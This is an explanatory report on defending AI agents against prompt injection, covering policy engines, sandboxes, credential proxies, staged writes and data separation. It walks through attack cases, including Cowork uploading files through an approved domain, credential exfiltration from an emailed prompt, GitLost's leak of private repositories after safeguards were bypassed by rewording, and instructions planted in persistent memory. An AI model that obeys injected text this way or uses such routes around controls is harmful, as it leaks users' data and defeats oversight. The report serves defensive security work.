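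The reported false-alarm rates may also be too low, because the researchers refined their rules on benchmark runs. Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as a search through every file in a folder, which opens the secret files along with the rest. The recorded agents couldn't react to a refusal, so Sistla and colleagues separately had a hostile agent try to get around Tether on ten tasks. It succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never succeeded after they fixed gaps in the tracing. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name.

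### Attack success, completed work and delay

Luo and colleagues describe how AgentGuard works, but they report no attack success, task completion or delay. Their paper therefore shows that a central policy server is easy to connect, not that it stops attacks. (A different system with the same name appeared in September.)

Shi and colleagues evaluated Progent much more fully, using two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents handle banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. ASB covers ten other agent scenarios. GPT-4o powered the agents and wrote a policy for each task. For AgentDojo, the researchers also added general rules that allowed harmless read-only tools. Singh and Srinivasa quote the AgentDojo completion figures. The table lists these results beside those for LeanGuard, the engine from Sankar and colleagues, on the DTap benchmark.

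| Engine and test | Attack success, without → with | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | about the same |
| LeanGuard, DTap, direct attacks | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| LeanGuard, DTap, telecom tasks only | 55.1% → 2.4% | about 75% in both |

LeanGuard greatly reduced task completion on DTap because of the permissions the researchers chose. They let agents read but not write, so tasks that had to change something failed. Telecom tasks rarely required changes, and their completion rate hardly fell. An engine can therefore get an excellent security score by refusing legitimate work, so a team should always consider attack success together with the completion rate.

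Most of these tests used older or small models, which are easier to fool than current ones. Progent still helped the more resistant Claude Sonnet 4, reducing attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%. It also did better than a simpler defence that removed unneeded tools but ignored arguments, which supports checking a call's details. However, Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because booking either hotel is within the task. LeanGuard has a similar limit. In customer-service and travel runs, it reduced the success rate of attacks whose harm lies in the agent's written answer only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

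The checks themselves add little delay. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* timed a small file-copying job on an MCP server, which took about 2.3 milliseconds without checks. Simple controls added less than 0.4 milliseconds and a policy that follows chains of calls added 7 to 8 milliseconds, both too little for a user to notice. But Progent also needs extra model calls to write and update its policies, and these take far longer than the checks. Tether's tracing slowed its tests, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing the tracing with a faster method.

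### A registry of approved tools

A policy engine needs to know what each tool does. OpenAI recommends a registry that lists every approved capability with its owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. The entries for the support mailbox might look like this:

| Action | Owner | Expected effect | May use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Support manager | Reads customer messages | build-fixer | Approved |
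| Send email | Support manager | Sends text outside the company | build-fixer | Approved, under the email policy |
| Create forwarding rule | None yet | Copies future mail to another address | Nobody | New, blocked until review |

The last action arrived in a connector update, so the team didn't consider it when they approved the mailbox. It could leak mail long after the agent's task has ended. OpenAI also wants a review when an existing action changes, which is easier to miss than a new action. If an update adds a "bcc" field to the email tool, the tool keeps its name, and a rule that checks only the "to" field will let hidden recipients through.

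Software can detect many of these changes. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a cryptographic code to each tool's definition so the harness can detect changes to it. This check can't detect a remote service that changes its behaviour but keeps the same definition. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) rechecks whether a remote tool is trustworthy at the moment of use. In its tests, 95% of normal requests finished within 15.34 milliseconds, compared with 12.20 for OAuth alone. Without the checks that evidence of a tool's trustworthiness was recent, 20 of 190 attacks got through.

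The owner should also review each tool together with the agent's other tools. A short registry makes this easier and may improve the gateway's performance. *GatewayBench* (2026) compared seven MCP gateways while adding up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. Gateways that presented all tools in one flat list were fast and cheap with few tools, but became steadily slower and more expensive as the list grew. Gateways that organised tools in a hierarchy were much more resistant to attacks that came through the tools.

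### Limits at the resource itself

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For build-fixer, the repository itself should block any merge that no person has approved. The agent then can't bypass the rule by sending the request from a shell, because the repository applies it to every request. Supabase's read-only mode similarly limits a database, and it is more reliable than a gateway that reads each query to predict from its text whether it will change anything.

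The resource usually has less information about the task, though. The repository receives build-fixer's request to push a branch, but not the fact that Dana asked only for a checkout fix. The mail server has no record of which customer opened the ticket. A team therefore needs the gateway to enforce rules that depend on the task, and the resource to enforce limits that should hold for every task. The agent's credential must not include the right to change those limits, or the agent could switch off the repository's protection and then merge.

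### Writing and maintaining the rules

The security team and the engineers still need to write the policy together, because the security team knows which outcomes it fears and the engineers know what the work requires. Progent lets an organisation set general rules that task rules cannot override, much like the limit on an agent's permissions in delegated access.

Writing rules for a general-purpose computer is slow. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a Linux system that restricts what programs may do, took the security community around five years to develop. They had a language model draft Tether's rules, then tested each draft on benchmark runs and checked it against fixed safety requirements, such as secret data never reaching an outside server. This probably saves a lot of work, but people still have to choose the requirements. *AgentGuard* (2026), the September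 system, learns its rules from coding agents' past failures. On 100 tasks, it raised the share of adversarial steps that Claude Code handled correctly from 25.0% to 62.7%, so more than a third still went wrong. Rules learned from past failures may also not cover new kinds of attack.

Rules also become outdated. A team renames a repository, a supplier changes its address, or a temporary exception stays in place after it is no longer needed. People complain about rules that are too strict but not about rules that are too loose, so a policy probably loosens over time unless someone reviews it. OpenAI prefers exceptions that expire. It also wants refusals to include the limit responsible and the evidence that would justify an exception, because otherwise people may move their work to less controlled tools.

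The hardest problem is a need that appears only while the task is running. Suppose build-fixer discovers that the checkout bug comes from a currency library in another repository. A fixed policy would stop it there. Progent can change the policy during the task, using a language model to propose the new version. Since the model may have read poisoned text by then, a separate program compares the two versions. If P is the current policy, P′ the proposed one, and A(P) the set of all calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

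A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. Limiting email to one customer after the agent has looked up the address meets this condition. Adding access to the currency library does not, so it needs approval.

Only 6% of the policy changes in Shi and colleagues' tests needed approval. In their main test, the system approved all of them automatically to imitate a careless user, and attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time. Careful human review reduced that to zero. But Dana might receive far more requests, because an engineering investigation can lead to many more unexpected places than a benchmark task about hotel bookings or bank transfers. When build-fixer requests access to the currency library, the comparison can show her that the agent would gain access, but not whether the bug is real or an attacker's message sent the agent to look.

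## Limiting what the agent's environment can reach

Dana may approve access to the currency library when she shouldn't, and the security team may have left a gap in its rules. Designers who favour containment limit the damage from such mistakes by running the agent in an environment that lacks most of the files, credentials and network connections it could misuse.

Anthropic's engineers made a detailed case for this approach in May 2026. Since some attacks will get past training and classifiers, they rely first on limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, a blocked network connection stays blocked however persuasive the injected text is. Better models still need such limits because companies give them more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 it routinely gave Claude that much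 access, so although failures had become less likely, they could do more damage.

They also point out that the programs agents start read files and open network connections like any others. Engineers were hardening the software that restricts those operations long before agents existed. A tight boundary also lets people supervise an agent less closely. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, reduced permission prompts by 84%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows a similar principle, with network access off by default on a developer's machine.

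### Three ways to enclose an agent

Anthropic's May account describes a different boundary for each of its products.

| | Temporary server-side container | Operating-system sandbox | Local virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
| Isolated | Code execution, away from the user's computer | Shell commands' writes and network access | Code execution, with its own kernel, files and processes |
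| Shared | Anthropic's servers, with other customers | The developer's kernel and most readable files | A folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder |
| Suits | People who don't need it to work on local files | Developers who can read shell commands | Office workers who can't be expected to |

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files and network. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel bug could let code escape the container. For claude.ai, Anthropic uses gVisor, which intercepts requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. The files disappear after each session, which leaves little for an attacker to damage but gives the agent no lasting workspace.

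Claude Code needs the developer's own files and tools. Its sandbox uses macOS's built-in restrictions or, on Linux, a tool called bubblewrap. By default, a sandboxed command can read most of the computer, write only to the workspace and a few other folders, and connect to no outside host until somebody allows it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox must limit both file and network access. An agent with open network access could send out any key it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere could change the system to give itself network access.

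According to Anthropic's current documentation, this sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands. Claude's file tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points) run outside it. Docker doesn't work inside it, and most database drivers can't connect from it even to an allowed host. In both cases, Anthropic suggests running the commands outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. An engineering team may use Docker and databases all day, so much of the agent's work could end up running outside the sandbox.

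Administrators can require the sandbox and stop Claude from retrying a blocked command outside it. For unattended work, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a wider version of the sandbox. This also confines the file tools, MCP servers and hooks.

Cowork is for office work, and its users can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that never required users to approve exceptions. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some needed to reach databases on the host. Anthropic thinks moving the loop reduced security only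 minimally, since the virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs. The MCP servers, however, now run on the host like any other software the user installs.

Stronger isolation can be fast. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, Firecracker can start a small virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds. But the guide also cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because the virtual machine's security depends on the software that simulates its hardware.

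### Cowork's move to the cloud

The third pattern has become much less common since May. In July, Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile* (2026) reported that Cowork tasks now ran in the cloud by default. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* adds that since 6 October, all new tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run there, with no setting to switch back. Existing desktop deployments on other plans can still use the local virtual machine.

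Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a cloud design close to the first pattern. Each session gets a sandbox that Anthropic destroys afterwards. The sandbox can't reach private network addresses, and all its outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that it can't reconfigure. For Enterprise customers, the sandbox has no network access by default.

While the desktop app is open, a cloud session can still use it to read and write files in folders the user has connected on their computer, and to control a browser. Anthropic's servers process any local file the session opens. Companies that chose Cowork because it ran locally should check which version they now have.

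### Credentials the agent can use but not read

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents anything inside it from leaking them. Anthropic points out that this holds whether the cause is a careless user, a model taking a shortcut or an attacker. This is stronger than the IETF draft's requirement to keep credentials out of the model's context, because a shell command can read a key from a file and send it away without the model ever seeing it.

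Build-fixer still has to push code to GitHub, so something outside the sandbox has to use the key on its behalf. Claude Code's sandbox can now do this by "masking" a credential:

1. A command in the sandbox looks for the GitHub token and finds a placeholder created for this session.
2. The command sends its request with the placeholder. Its only route to the network is through a proxy outside the sandbox.
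3. The proxy decrypts the request, checks that this credential may go to this host, and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
4. The proxy encrypts the request again and forwards it to GitHub.

If injected text gets the agent to send the placeholder to another server, the attacker receives a useless string. Anthropic doesn't let a repository's own settings turn masking on, because a stranger could then use a repository to send the real token to a host they chose. Masking protects only credentials that someone has listed, and the decryption it depends on is still experimental.

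Claude Code's cloud sessions have a separate proxy for GitHub. The agent holds a limited credential, which the proxy checks and exchanges for the real one. When Anthropic launched these sessions, it said that the proxy made sure, for example, that the agent pushed only to the configured branch. Anthropic's current documentation describes a weaker check, in which the proxy refuses to delete branches but doesn't limit which branches a push can update. Teams that want this limit have to set it in GitHub, so those that relied on the launch description may need to check their branch protection.

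A proxy like this prevents theft of the key, but a fooled agent can still misuse the key through the proxy while the session lasts.

### Failures that Anthropic reported

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that worked before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a stranger's repository to review a change, and its settings include a hook, a command that runs at startup. Claude Code read those settings and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the answer before reading or running anything in the project's settings. The shell sandbox would probably not have helped, since hooks run outside it.

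The second failure occurred in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result shows that this attack was reliable but doesn't give a success rate for such attacks in general. The model's defences check for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction.

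Anthropic reports no fix in the model for this, and concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have worked. Claude Code's sandbox provides only part of that protection by default. Its list of allowed hosts starts empty, but sandboxed commands can read credential files unless someone blocks access. When a command tries to reach a new host, the developer may be asked to allow it, and a developer who has already been tricked into running the attack may well agree. A newer setting suits this case better because it refuses unlisted hosts without asking.

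After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

In the third failure, data left Cowork through an approved domain. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its egress control allowed traffic to them. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions for Claude and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

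The security firm PromptArmor found this route, according to Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026). Researchers had already found the flaw in Claude Code in October 2025, before Cowork existed, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. Anthropic has since added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that accepts only the session's own token for requests to Anthropic, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as any other customer's.

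Anthropic's engineers noticed that the established isolation software held up in all their deployments, but their own additions, such as the proxy that checked destinations, failed. A team that builds its own containment should probably spend most of its review time on the parts it wrote.

### Every function behind an allowed domain

After the third failure, Anthropic's engineers concluded that allowing a domain gives access to every function reachable there, including uploads to other people's accounts. Anthropic had previously thought of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations.

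A code host illustrates the problem because it serves private and public repositories from one domain. Suppose Dana's company keeps its private payments repository there, along with a public toolkit for customers. Build-fixer reads a poisoned file while fixing the checkout bug. The table compares three egress rules, the last of which uses a proxy that accepts only the session's own credential and serves only the payments repository.

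| Request to the code host | Allow the domain | Allow reading only | Proxy limited to payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the payments code | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Push a fix to payments | allowed | refused | allowed |
| Push payments code to a stranger's public repository | allowed | refused | refused |
| Paste payments code into a comment on the public toolkit | allowed | refused | refused |

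A domain rule can't distinguish between these four requests because they all go to the same domain. The read-only rule blocks both leaks, but it also blocks the fix. It can still be a good default, and NVIDIA's agent sandbox, OpenShell, starts with read-only access to GitHub. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a related option for Codex that allows only the web request types meant for retrieving information. Those requests can still carry some data out in their URLs, so this option reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't eliminate it.

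The proxy handles all four correctly because it checks the repository as well as the domain. Anthropic's GitHub proxy applies a similar rule to GitHub API requests and refuses those for repositories that aren't attached to the session.

Suppose the fix also requires a change to the public toolkit, and Dana attaches both repositories to the session. The proxy would have to allow the comment in the last row, because it can't detect that the text came from payments. File labels like Tether's might catch the leak. A simpler solution is to use two sessions and give the one that can write to the toolkit access to only that repository. Dana would have to transfer the necessary details herself, which is inconvenient but lets her check what becomes public.

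Wildcards make allowlists much broader than they look. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* warns that a wildcard for a cloud provider covers storage belonging to all of its customers, including any attacker who opens an account. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions, which is meant to let agents install software easily, includes wildcards for Amazon's and Google's services. A team with sensitive code has good reason to replace it with a shorter list.

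The effectiveness of even a short list of allowed hosts depends on how the proxy identifies a destination. The proxy in Claude Code's local sandbox normally relies on the host name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that a program could exploit this to reach hosts that aren't on the list. Decrypting and inspecting the traffic gives a stronger check, but requires the team to run another proxy and manage its certificates.

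### Instructions that outlast the session

Destroying the sandbox after each task removes any program an attacker left running there, but not text that the agent saved elsewhere. Suppose build-fixer reads a poisoned support ticket and writes in its project notes that it should copy every new complaint into a shared file. The sandbox disappears when the session ends, but the notes remain in the repository. The next session loads them at startup, and the instruction now looks like the team's own guidance, even though the new task may involve no untrusted content.

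Anthropic lists several places where this can happen, including the product's memory, instruction files, shared workspaces and the saved state of scheduled agents. It describes the threat as growing but doesn't report an actual case. Anthropic has since increased the opportunities by extending memory across chat and cloud tasks in Cowork in August. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* confirms that details from a task carry back into chat, while local sessions don't use memory. Something Claude picks up from a stranger's document during a task could therefore influence a later, unrelated conversation.

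Scheduled tasks carry a similar risk. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that a single successful injection can create a scheduled task that runs every night until someone notices.

Some of these routes are easier to close than others. Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from changing the files that control its permissions, hooks and MCP servers, because a change there could run without restrictions at the next launch. But a coding agent has to edit ordinary project files, and any of them can contain a planted instruction. Users can delete items from Cowork's memory, or turn memory off before a task that involves outside material. A team can review changes to notes in a repository as carefully as it reviews code. Anthropic expects more products to scan saved material when a session starts, though a scanner can also miss planted instructions.

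### Mailboxes and chat accounts

Containment is much weaker once an agent has a connected mailbox or chat account. Suppose build-fixer runs in a cloud sandbox with no network access, and Dana connects the support mailbox with permission to send. A poisoned ticket contains instructions to forward other customers' complaints to a stranger. The agent calls the email tool, and the mail service sends the message. The sandbox's network block doesn't stop it, because Anthropic routes connector traffic through its own servers instead of the session's network. Keeping the connector's token outside the sandbox doesn't stop it either, because the agent can use the email tool without holding the token.

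Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does." Cowork's network rules also don't apply to its web search, its web fetching tool or MCP servers, so an administrator can't disconnect the agent by setting network access to "none". When Claude controls the user's screen directly, no sandbox separates it from the applications there.

Chat poses a further problem because other agents may read the messages. A sandbox would not have stopped Clinton's incident agent from getting its fix written, because posting to Slack was part of its job.

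A connector is also part of the agent's environment, so a team can leave it out or give it fewer powers. Anthropic recommends limiting what each tool can do. But an agent that answers customers can't do its job without their messages and some way to reply. Containment therefore protects a coding agent better than a support agent, since much of the coding agent's work can happen on files inside the boundary. For the support agent's mailbox, the team could choose a draft-only connector such as Google's and leave the sending to a person or a separate program.

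## Letting the agent propose changes and a separate step commit them

A draft-only mailbox is a simple example of a staged write. A poisoned ticket may get build-fixer to draft a message containing other customers' complaints, but no outsider receives it unless a person or program with a separate credential sends it.

An agent can do much of its work with read-only access, so its environment doesn't have to contain write credentials. An attacker who takes over the agent can then only produce a bad proposal, which a second component must accept before anything changes. Checking a proposal is also easier than monitoring and controlling a live session, because the proposal is finished data that a program can inspect, edit or discard before it touches the real system.

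Software teams have worked this way for years. When a developer opens a pull request, automated tests run, a colleague reads the change, and the main code stays the same until someone merges the pull request. Build-fixer can go through the same process as Dana. It is harder to say whether this also works for small writes that nobody reviews, such as comments and labels.

### The three layers of GitHub Agentic Workflows

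GitHub Agentic Workflows applies staging to almost everything an agent writes. It runs an agent such as Copilot, Claude or Codex inside GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview in June and suggested using it to sort new issues (bug reports and requests), analyse failed builds and update documentation.

An ordinary GitHub Actions job is a poor place to run an agent because, by default, the programs in it share the same credentials and can contact any host. Those defaults are convenient for a script that does the same thing every time. GitHub's *Under the hood*, from March 2026, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. The design therefore has three layers, listed here from top to bottom.

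| Layer | What it enforces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The stages of a run, and what each stage may pass to the next | A stage permits too much |
| Configuration | Which components run, what they can connect to and which credentials each one gets | Someone grants a token or a domain that is too broad |
| Substrate | Separation between the agent's container, the trusted containers and the machine | A bug in the firewall, the container software or the kernel |

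Each layer limits the damage from failures above it. Suppose the plan lets a workflow open any number of pull requests. A hijacked agent could flood the team with them, but the configuration still gives it no credential to merge them. If an administrator also puts an overly powerful token in the gateway's container, the substrate stops the agent from copying the token out, although the agent may be able to misuse it through the gateway.

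The upper layers can't make up for failures below them. An agent that breaks out of its container may get around every other rule. GitHub's *Security Architecture* also acknowledges that the planning layer doesn't protect against wrongly assigned permissions.

### One run, from a text file to a comment

Suppose Dana's company wants an agent to answer new issues on its public toolkit. Dana writes the workflow as a text file, with settings at the top and instructions in ordinary English below. In plain words, the settings might be:

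```
WORKFLOW: answer toolkit issues
start         when someone opens an issue
read          the toolkit repository
connect to    GitHub
may propose   one comment, on the issue that started the run
```

A compiler turns this into a standard Actions file with fixed permissions. It checks the settings and pins outside components to exact versions. In strict mode, it refuses to compile a workflow that gives write permission to the agent's own job or allows a wildcard domain.

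When a customer opens an issue, the system cleans the text before the agent sees it, for example by disabling HTML tags and removing links to unapproved sites. This doesn't remove malicious instructions written in ordinary English. GitHub can also hide text from the agent based on who wrote it, and does so by default in public repositories, but a workflow that answers strangers has to let the agent see some of their text.

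The agent then starts in its own container with permission to read. Three trusted components handle its traffic:

- The firewall sends web requests through a proxy that allows only listed domains.
- The model proxy holds the key for the language model.
- The MCP gateway starts each MCP server in a separate container and holds the servers' credentials.

In March, GitHub said it wanted agents to have no access to secrets. The current working draft of its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), dated 1 October, lets the agent hold a read-only token but forbids write credentials from reaching it by any route.

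To reply to the customer, the agent calls what looks like an ordinary comment tool. The server behind the tool can't contact GitHub. It checks that the request has the right structure and adds it as a line in a file. To create an issue and then comment on it, the agent can refer to the issue by a temporary number, which a later job replaces with the real one. After the agent finishes, the file goes into GitHub's storage, where the later jobs collect it.

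First, a detection job gives the proposed writes to a second model, which by default is the same kind the agent used. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this model checks them for prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious code. The job has no write permission, and it stops the run if it finds a threat or the check itself fails.

Teams can weaken this step, though, by switching it off or using a warning mode that lets flagged writes through. GitHub's *feat* (2026), the public record of a code change to the product, contains an example from July. The detection model produced no result, and the workflow opened a pull request anyway, with a warning that somebody had to review it.

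If the proposal passes, a separate job with write permission takes over. It refuses any type of write that the workflow doesn't list and limits the number of writes, so an agent allowed three pull requests can't open thirty. It also removes unapproved links and strings that look like credentials. The job has only the permissions its writes require, so one that posts comments can't change code. The comment can go only to the issue that started the run, unless Dana has let the agent choose a target.

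An attacker who controlled every word the agent wrote could therefore get one comment posted under one issue. GitHub's specification lists this as a remaining risk, because an agent may produce content that looks legitimate and stays within the limits but is wrong for its context. The only remedies it offers are monitoring and periodic review.

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, the company Noma Security published an attack that needed only one comment. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a workflow with four relevant settings:

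1. It started when someone assigned an issue.
2. It read the issue's title and text.
3. It could post a comment in reply.
4. It could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files from a public repository and a private one and posted their contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but the researchers got past them by trying different wordings.

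Noma sells agent security, including access control and monitoring, so it benefits when companies worry about attacks like this one. The demonstration, which ran in Noma's own repositories, proves that this configuration can leak but doesn't show how many companies use it. But Levi published the recorded run and the issue, so the central claim is easy to check.

The workflow failed to keep the contents of private repositories from public readers. Levi explained in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* that the agent had access to many repositories, took input from anyone, and could publish data by posting a comment. A similar attack had worked on GitHub's MCP server in 2025. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* called the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". GitHub's newer product added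 staging, but this workflow still had all three.

### Why staging let the comment through

GitHub's controls would treat a comment like Noma's as follows.

| Control | Effect on the comment |
|---|---|
| No write credential for the agent | None, because the write job posts the comment |
| Firewall | None, because the workflow needs to contact GitHub |
| Filter by type | Passes, because the workflow permits comments |
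| Filter by number | Passes, because there is only one |
| Filter by content | Passes, if the file contains no credentials or unapproved links |
| Detection job | May notice the injection, but doesn't check by default for private text in a public comment |

The detection job is the most likely to stop the leak, but it relies on a model recognising an attack. In Noma's test, the attacker could keep rewording the request until a model complied.

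Staging withholds write access from the agent, but the attacker in GitLost didn't need to steal that access because the team wanted the workflow to post comments. The harm came from a comment that contained the contents of a private file. The agent had read the file using a valid permission that it didn't need for answering a public issue.

### A narrower token or a rule about readers

A read-only token limited to one repository would have stopped the attack. The agent could still have followed the malicious instructions, but GitHub's servers would have denied its request for the private file.

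This is close to GitHub's default. The agent can read the workflow's own repository and public ones, but somebody has to add a token before it can read other private repositories. A separate setting can limit the agent's GitHub tools to the current repository, but if the team leaves it out, the tools can read everything the token covers, so the token is the firmer limit. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), Noma also recommends minimal permissions and limits on what agents post publicly.

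The narrow token has a cost, because the agent can no longer consult an internal design document to answer a customer's question. A team that wants this needs a rule tying private reads to private outputs. Let R be the set of repositories the agent has read during the run, and let P(x) be the set of people who can read x. The write job may post to a destination d only if

P(d) ⊆ P(r) for every r in R

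The agent can post a comment only if everyone who can see it already has access to everything the agent has read. Everyone can read issues on the public toolkit, but only employees can read the payments repository. Once the agent has read payments, the rule blocks it from commenting on toolkit issues but still lets it comment on issues in payments.

The rule would also block a harmless reply such as "thanks, we can reproduce this", unless the system used labels to track which data went into the reply. A team could have a person review blocked replies, but the reviewer would have to recognise private material, which is easy for a customer list and much harder for a paragraph of technical documentation.

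GitHub was working on such a rule before Noma published. In March it promised controls that would account for whether a repository was public or private. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains that the product tracked private data but didn't yet block its release, so the filter on incoming text "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

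GitHub said little publicly about GitLost itself. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that the company hadn't replied to questions from The Register or added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories to the documentation.

On 12 July, six days after Noma's post, GitHub merged a change that lets a workflow opt out of its protections against private data flowing to public places. The opt-out implies that these protections now apply by default. One appears to restrict the agent to public repositories, and another checks whether the destination of a write is public. Strict mode rejects a blanket opt-out but accepts exemptions for named servers. The change doesn't mention GitLost, and the opt-out was already in the gateway's specification, so GitHub may have planned it anyway. Either way, the defaults now address the boundary that failed, between private and public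 data, and teams with older installations should check that they have these protections.

### Pull requests, email, chat and databases

Staging keeps a proposal harmless only if the proposal itself is private. Anyone can read a pull request in a public repository as soon as the agent opens it. Review before merging protects the code, but by then any secret in the description is already public. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, describes a leak in which publication alone was the harm: coding agents put more than 13,000 internal screenshots in public repositories.

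Email fits the pattern better, because a draft stays in the company's mailbox. GitHub's specification allows its write jobs to use outside services, as long as each service's credential stays in the step that needs it. A team could build a similar step that holds the only credential for sending mail and checks each recipient against the ticket.

The sending step must send exactly the text it checked. In GitHub's design, the agent has finished before the checks begin, but an agent that keeps running with access to the mailbox could change a draft after Dana approves it. Dana may also miss a leak in the original draft, because a sentence about a failed payment looks the same whether it came from this customer's ticket or another's.

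Chat is harder to stage because people expect quick answers. If someone has to approve every message, an agent that helps during an outage loses much of its value. An automatic step can limit the agent to one channel and a few messages, but it can't predict what readers will do with them. Clinton's incident agent used an ordinary Slack message to ask another agent for a fix, and that message would probably have passed both limits.

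For a database, the agent can propose a command and leave a separate program to run it inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can cancel as a whole. The program counts the rows the command would change and cancels the transaction if there are too many. It has to count them when it runs the command, because the data may have changed since the agent read it. A row count catches a command that would delete the whole customer table, but not one that changes a single customer's bank details. Once the program commits the change, other systems may act on it, for instance by sending a refund, and restoring the old value won't reverse the refund.

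Some tasks also need the result of a write before they can continue. Build-fixer can run tests in its sandbox without changing anything outside it, and a temporary number can stand in for an issue that doesn't exist yet. But if Build-fixer has to ask a customer which browser they use, it can't continue with a placeholder, so it must end the run and start another when the answer arrives.

Staging can't undo a sensitive read in any of these systems. To draft a reply or correct a record, the agent has to read the customer's data. Rejecting the proposal doesn't remove that data from the model's context, the model provider's servers or any logs that captured it. The rejected proposal may contain the data too, so the team has to restrict who can open the stored files from each run. While the run continues, the agent may also be able to send the data out through an allowed domain or another connector.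 The team therefore has to decide before the run starts which records the agent may read.

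## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent's decisions

In GitLost, the same model read a stranger's issue and then decided which files to fetch and what to post. The designs covered so far limit the damage a model can do if such text misleads it. Data separation is meant to keep the text away from the component that chooses actions, which can't follow a stranger's instructions if it never reads them.

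The best argument for this approach is that people can prove it works without trusting any model. A model's plan depends only on what the model receives and on chance. If the planner receives only Dana's request, a customer's email can't change the plan, whatever the email contains and however susceptible the model is to manipulation. Computer scientists call this property noninterference, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a theorem about it that covers an agent of this kind. Training and classifiers, by contrast, only make attacks less likely to succeed. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% a failing grade in security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

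Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions is difficult because the agent often has to read some of that text before it can know what to do. The designs below differ mainly in how much they let the planner learn from it.

### One model to plan and another to read

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two language models. A planner takes the user's request and can use tools, while a reader handles untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them and gives the planner only variable names, such as $VAR1, in place of the untrusted content.

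Suppose Dana tells build-fixer: "The customer's latest email names the developer who is working on the checkout problem. Send her our debug log." An attacker has got two lines into that email. One orders the agent to forward other customers' complaints to an outside address. The other says that the developer's address has changed, and gives the attacker's address instead. The two models would work as follows:

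1. The planner asks for the latest email. The software stores the text as $VAR1 and tells the planner only the name.
2. The planner asks the reader to find the developer's address in $VAR1. The software stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The planner sends the debug log to $VAR2.

The order to forward complaints fails because the only model that reads it cannot send anything. But the false address works, because the reader copies it into $VAR2 and the planner sends the log to the attacker without reading the address. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw two years later.

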